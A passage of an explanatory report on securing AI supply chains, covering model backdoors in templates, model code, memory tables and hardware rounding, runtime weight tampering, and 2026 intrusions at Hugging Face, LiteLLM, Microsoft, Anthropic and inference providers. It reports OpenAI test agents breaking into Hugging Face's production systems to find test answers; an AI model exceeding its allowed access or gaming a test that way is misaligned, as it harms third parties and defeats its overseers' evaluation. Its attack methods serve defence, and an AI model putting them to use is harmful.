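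A backdoor in the template is readable, unlike one in the weights, so an engineer could compare the template with the original developer's version or replace it with a trusted copy. Checking templates across the whole hub also looks feasible. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, or about one for every 575 files. Reviewers could examine the common templates once and flag the rest. A person would still have to read the flagged ones, since some would be harmless edits made by volunteers to fix errors.

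### Code that comes with the model

Some models have an unusual internal structure and come with their own Python code, which engineers must run to load or train them. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this code to steal a company's private fine-tuning data. They assumed that the victim trains on a machine with no outside connection and that the attacker can later only send questions to the finished model.

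The attack has three stages:

1. During fine-tuning, the malicious code watches the tokens passing through the model for patterns typical of passwords, access keys or phone numbers.
2. It pairs each secret it finds with a numbered question and trains the model to answer that question with the secret and a short check code.
3. Once the model is in service, the attacker asks the numbered questions and uses the check codes to tell real secrets from invented ones.

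The code also hides this extra training from the engineers by leaving its own loss out of the training log, although the logged loss can still drift a little as the weights change. It changes weights only in the last layers to limit the damage to the model's intended task.

Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in datasets for writing code, answering medical questions and summarising text, then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on them. The attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets character for character. The model did its proper task nearly as well as before, and the attack evaded code audits and filters that look for unsafe content or improbable text.

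Keeping the training machine offline doesn't help, because the secrets are stored in the model's weights and leave the machine when the company deploys the model. The attacker must be able to query the model, so Calder Mutual's internal assistant would be harder to exploit than a chatbot on its public website, unless the attacker also had an employee's login.

The company could choose models that run on code from a well-maintained public library, but this would rule out many popular ones. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require code supplied with the model. They also cite research that found more than 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically, across five platforms that do not isolate it. Removing secrets from the training data also helps, though companies often miss some. Li and colleagues report that in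 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

Model code can also contain a backdoor in the structure of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared this kind with two kinds of backdoor in the weights, by fine-tuning backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and the one made by editing weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the new data. The structural backdoor still worked after many passes. Fine-tuning doesn't change the structure, so an engineer who suspects the model code has to replace that code.

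### What a signature proves

Model signing lets a customer check that a download is exactly what its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed one line of a template or one weight, the hashes won't match. A hash without a signature protects less, because an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for signing models in 2025.

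A signature covers only the files on the publisher's list. If the list leaves out the template, the model code or an adapter, an attacker can change that file and the signature will still be valid. Quantisation changes the bytes of the file, so the original developer's signature does not apply to a volunteer's GGUF copy. Calder Mutual would have to trust the volunteer or do the conversion itself from the signed original. Fogel and colleagues note that ordinary software has established standards for tracing a product from its source to the customer, but that nothing equivalent protects the templates of open models.

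A signature proves who published a model, but not that the model is harmless. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model, and so can an intruder who steals the publisher's key. An honest publisher may also sign one unknowingly after fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset, one of the dangers described in Microsoft's *Trained to betray*.

### Backdoors that wait for the customer

A dishonest publisher can also design a backdoor that stays inactive until the customer adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers that customers adapt by "visual prompt learning". The customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that is added to every image to steer the model towards a new task. Calder Mutual might use this method to make a general image model sort photographs of damaged cars.

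The BadBone backdoor works only when the learned pattern and the trigger appear together, so tests on the model as downloaded are unlikely to find it. The attacker cannot see or influence the customer's pattern but can imitate the way the customer will make it, using similar images. The attack repeats two steps. First, the attacker freezes the model and learns a pattern, as the customer would. Then the attacker freezes the pattern and trains the model to minimise

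L = a · L_triggered + b · L_clean + c · L_original

The losses on triggered and clean examples work as in ordinary data poisoning, but the attacker measures them on images like the customer's. L_original, the loss on images from the model's original training, keeps the model good at its first task so that the customer has no reason to reject it. The attacker chooses a, b and c to balance the three aims.

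On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate reached 98.66% with one common model. The attack also worked when the customer used a different form of pattern from the attacker's. Most of the backdoored models got past the six existing defences the researchers tried.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning switches on. The attacker plants the backdoor, then hides it, mainly by adjusting the model's final layers. Customers often retrain only those layers to save computing power, which disturbs the concealment and reactivates the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models that the customer retrains in full. It also lists several earlier attacks of this type, including FAB, which was developed on language models. FAB uses simulated fine-tuning to find weights that look harmless at first but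 become malicious after real fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data may activate a backdoor instead of weakening it. Engineers should repeat their safety tests on the fine-tuned model, though the tests can still miss the trigger.

### Backdoors in a model's memory tables

Some recent language models have an extra component that looks up short sequences of words in large tables of learned values. A "gate" then controls how strongly each value affects the model's processing. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor placed in one version of this component, called Engram, that leaves the model's conventional weights unchanged. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) credits the work to the firm that also helped produce the chat-template study.

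In a controlled test model, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. The backdoor activated on only 0.1% of closely matched inputs without the trigger, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs was 99.6%. When the researchers restored the clean values in the tables or closed the gates, the attack success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory component.

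The results were weaker on the harder task of making models comply with harmful requests. Success rates were 47.8% and 64.0% on two standard collections, and at most 0.9% when the backdoor was dormant. A security team that hashes only the main weights would miss the change, but it would detect it by also hashing the tables and comparing them with a trustworthy original.

### The same weights on a different chip

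Even a model that passes every test on one computer may behave differently on another. Chips round arithmetic results slightly differently, and normally the differences are too small to matter. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes how the security firm trained a model so that such a difference would trigger unwanted behaviour. A neuron suppressed the behaviour on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, but not on an Apple computer. In one experiment, a model with the same weights refused a request on one machine and answered it on the other. In another, the model ran a command on the Apple machine but not on the Nvidia one.

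Hashes and signatures can't detect this, because the file is identical on both machines. CertiK recommends testing a model on the hardware where it will run, but a new chip or a software update could change the rounding again, so the test would have to be repeated. An attacker would need a good idea of the victim's hardware, so the method suits a chosen victim better than a broad attack.

### Tampering with the machine underneath

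A hash check verifies a model's file on disk, but the model runs from a copy in memory. Eclypsium, which sells protection for hardware and firmware (the low-level software built into a machine's components), described this weakness in an October 2026 report. It calls the difference between the verified file and the running copy an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Any component with enough privileges can change the weights, adapters or system prompt after the check.

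Eclypsium, in partnership with Nvidia, demonstrated the attack on Nvidia equipment. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) describes two cases in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that the attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

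According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), Eclypsium argues elsewhere in its report that firmware, memory controllers and the small processors used to manage servers each offer a way to influence a model. It suggests that a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software packages or weaken the checks that verify a website's identity. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. Eclypsium also expects the attack to work on other makers' hardware and warns that governments could use it against selected people. The two demonstrations make these claims plausible but do not test them.

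According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this kind of attack. Both companies may be right, since the danger depends on whether an operator has switched those protections on. An intruder would also need deep access to the machine, and with that access could often steal data or shut the service down more simply. Altering the model would appeal most to an attacker who wanted to influence its answers for a long time without being noticed. A restart would clear the altered memory, but compromised firmware could repeat the change each time the machine started.

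Other work supports the claim that a model's weights can be changed while it runs. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. The attacker only needs to get a malicious package into the software around the model and does not have to tamper with firmware. The researchers, whose company sells a monitoring product for GPUs, argue that security tools designed for ordinary processors miss the change.

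Attackers can also exploit physical weaknesses in memory chips. In a "Rowhammer" attack, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an experiment on an Nvidia A6000 in which flipped bits cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Users would notice damage on that scale, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that two research teams later independently used flipped bits in GPU memory to take full control of the host machine. Their attacks work only if the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, is off. It is off by default in the machine's startup settings, so turning it on is a simple precaution.

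The main defence against a compromised host is hardware attestation. As the machine starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the firmware and software, then signs the hashes with a key built into the hardware. A separate service compares the hashes with an approved list and releases the model's decryption key only if they match. For AI systems on a customer's own premises, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) recommends verifying the machine before giving it models and credentials.

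Attestation is usually paired with confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts a program's memory so the rest of the machine cannot read it. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator runs the host, installs its firmware and keeps the service available, but should never see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. Someone who broke into the operator's systems could then still interrupt the service, but would find it much harder to alter a model unnoticed.

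Attestation confirms that a machine started with approved software, but that software may be unsafe. If Calder Mutual's approved list included a malicious Python module like the one in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's experiment, the measurements would match and the module could rewrite the weights from inside the protected area. A model that was backdoored before it arrived would also pass. Attestation also relies on the lowest layers of the hardware. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) argues that an attacker who controls those layers can defeat every check above them.

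Some tools are also still immature. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking a model's weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of measurements from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

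## How do intruders break into the systems that build AI?

Most of the tampering described so far requires access that an outsider doesn't start with, such as control of a model hub, a publisher's key or the software around a model. Intruders gained this kind of access in three well-documented cases in 2026. In one, intruders entered Hugging Face's production systems. In another, they published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. In the third, they spread a worm called Miasma through software projects, including one of Microsoft's.

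All three cases involve automation that AI companies share with the rest of the software industry. Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository. When someone changes the code, a build system fetches it, installs the packages it depends on, runs tests and security scans, and publishes the result. Hubs also process uploaded datasets automatically. These systems run without a person present, so they must hold their own credentials. Many of these are access tokens, which work like passwords for programs and are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. An intruder who steals a token that can publish releases can reach everyone who installs them.

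### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its public service. Eleven days later, the company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and they had gone looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems.

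Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over the whole campaign, between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 4,900 of these came in the first two days, when the agents were still preparing, according to the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but software that can try thousands of things in a weekend can succeed even when most attempts fail.

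Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, where a program called a worker reads it so that visitors can preview the first rows. The agents got in by uploading malicious datasets that exploited this worker in two ways.

In one method, the agents stole files without running any code. Some data formats let a dataset refer to data stored in a separate file. The agents published a dataset that referred to files on the worker's machine, and the worker read those files and returned their contents as if they were rows of data. According to noze, the software checked remote addresses against an approved list but did not check local ones. The agents obtained the worker's source code and the credentials in its settings.

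The other method let the agents run their own commands. A dataset's configuration could contain a template, and the worker executed an expression in it as code, a flaw similar to SQL injection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that the template ran without a sandbox, which might have prevented the attack. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face's first disclosure described both methods as ways to run code, but the later timeline corrected this. The correction matters to defenders because a security team that watched only for unexpected programs would have missed the first theft of credentials.

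### From one worker to the source code

The agents then moved from the workers to other machines on the network, a step called lateral movement. Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across groups of machines called clusters. Each program runs in a container, which is supposed to keep it separate from other programs and from the machine it runs on.

Containers often need credentials to do their work, and the agents used these to request more from the cluster. They created a container with access to the entire underlying machine and took control of that machine. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes how the agents spread across eleven machines using containers that restarted themselves, so deleting the containers would not have removed the agents.

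They also read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single record that held 136 keys. Several of the credentials they found there or elsewhere opened a different part of the company:

- A credential for a connector that several clusters shared gave the agents administrator rights on two clusters within one second. The connector had far more power than it needed because of a configuration error.
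- A key for the company's private network let them connect a third-party test environment that they had already compromised, which brought 181 of the company's devices within reach.
- A signing key let them create identity tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine, so they no longer had to steal them.
- A token for GitHub, the service where Hugging Face keeps its source code, let them change that code and propose changes to it.

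According to trackr.live, nearly every step after the initial break-in used valid credentials or existing permissions. Software updates would therefore have done little to slow the agents once they were inside. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in one container to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents used their access to the source code on 13 July. OpenAI reports that they modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add a change to the main code. The pull request automatically started the build system, which ran a small program that contacted an outside address. This showed that the agents could run their own code in the system that builds Hugging Face's software. However, the change was never merged or released.

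### What the agents took and what the company checked

The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from the test and a related one. They also read records of searches on the dataset service. According to noze, Hugging Face's network logs rule out a bulk copy of the database behind that service. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

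Hugging Face checked whether the agents had altered its published software by comparing the hash of each package and container image with its expected value. All of them matched. This is strong evidence that the software was not altered, as long as the agents could not also change the expected values.

A matching digest cannot show that the source code was clean when the build system used it, so the company also reviewed the code. According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or changes to the build instructions, but OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that later disappeared. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face was describing what remained after the deletion. Neither account describes a change reaching users.

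Investigators found it harder to work out which credentials the agents had stolen, because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after recreating the encryption key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials visible in its logs, most of the stolen ones would still have worked.

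Some of those credentials were publicly accessible. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how researchers found Hugging Face keys and other stolen data in chains of shortened web links, where they had remained for more than two months. The keys no longer worked by then because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

The investigators tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

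### A security scanner that helped poison LiteLLM

Many companies use LiteLLM as the gateway between their employees and AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system ran it automatically. A group known as TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, according to Red Sky Alliance, a security organisation. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses that they believe let the attackers steal its publishing credentials:

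1. The build system did not pin Trivy to a particular version, so it could install a compromised release without anyone choosing to upgrade.
2. Every stage of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read information meant for other stages.
3. The credentials for publishing releases were in that environment, and they did not expire.

The Trivy scanner needed access to LiteLLM's code, but not to the credentials used to publish it. If LiteLLM had run the scan in a separate environment, the compromised version of Trivy could still have run, but it would not have found those credentials.

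The attackers then uploaded their versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. They never changed the main source code, so a customer would have found the extra code by comparing the package with the public repository, but not by inspecting the repository alone.

The version released at 10:39 UTC contained malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway program. Thirteen minutes later, the attackers released another version that added a type of file Python reads whenever it starts. With that version installed, the malicious code could run even if the user started a different Python program.

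According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and companies commonly keep the keys for their AI providers in them. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

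A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a machine belonging to researchers at the company FutureSearch. The security firm Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, just over an hour after the first malicious release.

LiteLLM estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and Red Sky Alliance estimates about three hours. The shorter estimate is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, because PyPI would have had to block the packages before FutureSearch discovered the problem. LiteLLM itself asks anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 UTC that day to check their version, and that is the safer period to use.

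Some victims may have installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because other AI tools depend on it and installing one of them could automatically bring in the latest version. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies the exact version of each package. At Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, if one engineer had set up the gateway from the latest package and another had used the official image that same morning, only the first would have exposed the company's keys.

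The consequences reached well beyond AI developers. The next day, NHS England (2026) told health organisations to look for the two versions, replace every secret that an affected device could reach, and report any sign of compromise immediately.

### A worm that started when a developer opened a project

Miasma is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself. It steals developers' credentials, which can give it access to more projects. By early June 2026, it had infected packages that the software company Red Hat published on npm, the main index for JavaScript code. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the worm compromised more than 90 package versions by misusing a legitimate publishing process, so the malicious code carried authentic signatures.

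Signatures would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack than at Red Hat, where the malicious code went through the official process and received a valid signature. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their code directly, so it would have failed a signature check if LiteLLM's build system had signed every release and customers had checked the signatures.

On 5 June, the Miasma worm reached Microsoft. VPN Central's *73 Microsoft GitHub repositories disabled after Miasma malware campaign* reports, citing the security firm StepSecurity, that a compromised contributor account added a malicious commit to durabletask, a Microsoft project for running long automated tasks. The worm targeted people who use coding tools such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. The malicious code ran when a developer opened the project in one of these tools, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating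 Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*.

Many coding tools read settings stored with a project's code, and some settings can start commands automatically when a developer opens the project. A legitimate project might use this feature to install the packages it needs. A developer who opened an infected project just to read the code could therefore run the worm without starting the program. The worm would then have the developer's permissions, and perhaps access to private code and cloud accounts.

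The attackers may have returned with credentials they already held. Someone, probably TeamPCP, had used stolen Microsoft secrets in an earlier attack in mid-May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). The software security company Cloudsmith suggested that Microsoft had never fully replaced the credentials from that breach. This would explain how the same project was compromised twice in about a month, but it is an outside firm's inference. *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* also includes Cloudsmith's account of the worm moving from Red Hat's packages to Microsoft's repositories. Both explanations could be partly right.

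GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, but the evidence supports only one infection by the worm. StepSecurity traces the shutdown to one malicious commit in one repository. *GitHub nukes 70 Microsoft repos, breaks pipelines, suspected worm infections* (Jones, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled all 73 within 105 seconds, which suggests an automated precaution rather than a finding about each repository. The worm may have infected others, but the shutdown doesn't show that it did. News reports disagree about how many were infected. TechRadar and The Next Web describe all 73 as compromised or hit, while The Hacker News (2026) calls them "impacted", citing the malware research group OpenSourceMalware.

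### The weaknesses behind all three attacks

In each case, software automatically processed something an outsider could control. Hugging Face's worker process opened an uploaded dataset, LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised scanner, and developers' coding tools acted on settings in an infected project. These systems also had access to valuable credentials. With those credentials, the attackers could exploit the trust other people placed in the victim.

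Hugging Face closed both routes through its dataset service and tightened its rules on which containers may run in its clusters. LiteLLM began pinning the tools in its build system to specific versions. It also plans to wait before adopting new releases, which gives others time to discover problems. Even a one-day wait would have protected a customer from both poisoned versions of LiteLLM. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

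Hugging Face and LiteLLM both replaced their exposed credentials. Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised machines, because new credentials would have been of little use while the agents could still read them. According to noze, Hugging Face also stopped containers from reaching the cloud service that supplies a machine's credentials. LiteLLM decided to split its build system into four isolated parts, one each for two kinds of test, security scans, and publishing. A compromised scanner should then have no access to the publishing credentials.

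LiteLLM is also replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. Each time the build system publishes, it proves its identity to the package index, which issues a credential that soon expires. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) describes a similar option, introduced a month before the intrusion, that lets users publish a model without storing a permanent token in their build system. Short-lived credentials are much less useful to someone who steals them, but an attacker who controls the build system while it is publishing could still misuse them. The infected Red Hat packages show how much damage an attacker can do through a legitimate publishing process.

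Customers also needed to know which releases they could trust. LiteLLM paused new releases, compared published versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code, and found no malicious code. It released a new version on 30 March. It now signs its container images and has deleted about 6,000 unused branches of its code that an attacker might have exploited.

Microsoft's repairs are less well documented. GitHub took the 73 repositories offline, and Microsoft says it restored them after a review. TechRadar reports that Microsoft also notified affected customers. The shutdown limited the worm's spread but interrupted automated builds at other organisations that relied on the code.

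Faster detection might have limited the damage at Hugging Face. Several of its security tools detected suspicious activity, but noze reports that nobody combined the signals into a complete picture during the attack. The agents did most of their work inside the company over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

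### Could the intruders have changed a model?

An intruder who can write to a repository or control a build system may be able to change a model, but access alone is not evidence that anyone did so. In these cases, the access allowed many more changes than are known to have been made.

| Case | Access that might have let an intruder change a model | Evidence of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Administrator rights on clusters, write access to source code, and users' accounts on the hub | A temporary change to private code; no sign of altered public models |
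| LiteLLM | Cloud credentials from customers' machines and malicious code inside their gateways | Two poisoned releases; effects on customers' models unknown |
| Miasma | Developers' credentials and write access to at least one Microsoft repository | At least one malicious commit; no documented change to a model |

At Hugging Face, the most direct way to change a model may have been to use exposed credentials rather than break in. OpenAI reports that its agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Someone with one of these credentials could potentially replace a model in that user's repository. People who downloaded the replacement would see the right publisher's name and, unless the publisher signed its models, would have little reason to suspect it.

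The evidence that Hugging Face's software is unchanged is stronger than the evidence that the models on its hub are unchanged. The company compared every software package with a list of expected digests, but for models it reported that it found no evidence of tampering. Users often upload new versions of their models, so a changed file is not suspicious in itself, and investigators would have to look for uploads that the owner did not make. The agents also had no obvious reason to alter models, since they were looking for test answers. According to Fortune, they made every potentially destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal or a hostile government with the same access might have behaved very differently.

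LiteLLM could check its own releases but not what the attackers did with its customers' credentials, so a customer that stored its models in the cloud would have to investigate for itself. If the malware had run at Calder Mutual, engineers would need to replace the stolen keys and search the cloud logs for unexpected changes to stored models. They should also compute the hash of each checkpoint and compare it with a record made before 24 March. Without an earlier record or a clean backup, they could keep the attackers from returning but might never know whether the claims assistant was still running the model they had trained.

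## How do outsiders gain access to an AI system already in use?

Outsiders can get into a working AI system without touching the machines used to build it. They can exploit the access it gives them when companies let contractors use their AI systems, connect those systems to other business software, send prompts to inference providers or have assistants read email from strangers. They can also attack an assistant's web application, as the researchers who broke into McKinsey's Lilli did.

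### A contractor's access to a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company released it only to named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* cites a Bloomberg News report that a small group of outsiders began using the model the day it was announced.

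The group gathered information about unreleased AI models in its private channel on the chat service Discord. It reportedly guessed the web address of Mythos from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the guess drew on information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. One member also worked as a contractor for Anthropic, which gave the group part of the access it needed. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove it had access, and was still using the model when the report appeared on 21 April. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

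Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. It did not confirm the guessed address or the contractor's role, but the live demonstration is still good evidence that the group could use the model.

Guessing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model, because a server can check whether each credential covers the model requested. The contractor's access was therefore probably the more important part of the method. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The Discord group's success is weak evidence for his other conclusion, that China must already have breached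 the model.

### Connected business software

Most large companies use many outside products for sales, hiring and administration, and these products often connect to one another. A tool that transcribes meetings might hold a token that lets it read calendars and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. An intruder who finds a flaw in the tool may be able to use that token, even if the company's own software is secure.

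In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier, and it was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents exploited third-party software for sales, HR and IT, and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

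Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of these systems, but said they did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, along with basic account records. None of this would have let Cathedral alter a model, but a real attacker could use internal messages and staff records to write a convincing fake email to an engineer with more valuable access.

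The 12-hour figure probably leaves out some of the work. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the third-party products, where its agents succeeded.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed fixes. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the company also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

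The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and failing to disclose all its activity, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the findings significant and the underlying problem common, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

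The connectors that AI assistants use can have similar weaknesses. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around this standard. In controlled experiments, its researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. By late November 2026, developers had released fixes for the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had none.

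### Fake secrets in two million prompts

A company that doesn't run its own model sends its prompts to an inference provider, possibly through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. Every company along the route can read the whole prompt and the answer. Customers can choose a Zero Data Retention setting, under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them.

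To test what happens to prompts, researchers at the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million of them, each containing fake secrets, to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the researchers found three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and retention settings had been ignored.

The fake secrets were canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that they included unique web links and working AWS keys for empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant someone had obtained that prompt. Dragos could then look up which model, aggregator and privacy setting the prompt had used.

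The researchers also mapped the companies that handled their requests. They included a link to an image on their own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the request. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each company on the route wrapped the error message it received from the next company in its own, which exposed the chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes they traced included a system they could not identify.

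Attackers had broken into at least three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers stole every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own user accounts so they could return. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

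Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, Zero Data Retention could not have protected those requests, because it limits only what the provider keeps afterwards. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had Zero Data Retention switched on.

Other people read prompts without breaking in. One online marketplace sends requests to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers offered models cheaply and logged everything customers sent. KBY Technologies describes someone on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a server. Dragos also found an aggregator quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace, so a customer could have used these sellers without knowing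 it.

Dragos also found that some companies appeared to ignore privacy settings. An unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in over half of the prompts its models received from Dragos. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked for no data collection or no retention. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so the rest must have come from a stored record.

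*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of the requests were marked for no retention. MiniMax has turned this monitoring off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

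### How providers and OpenRouter responded

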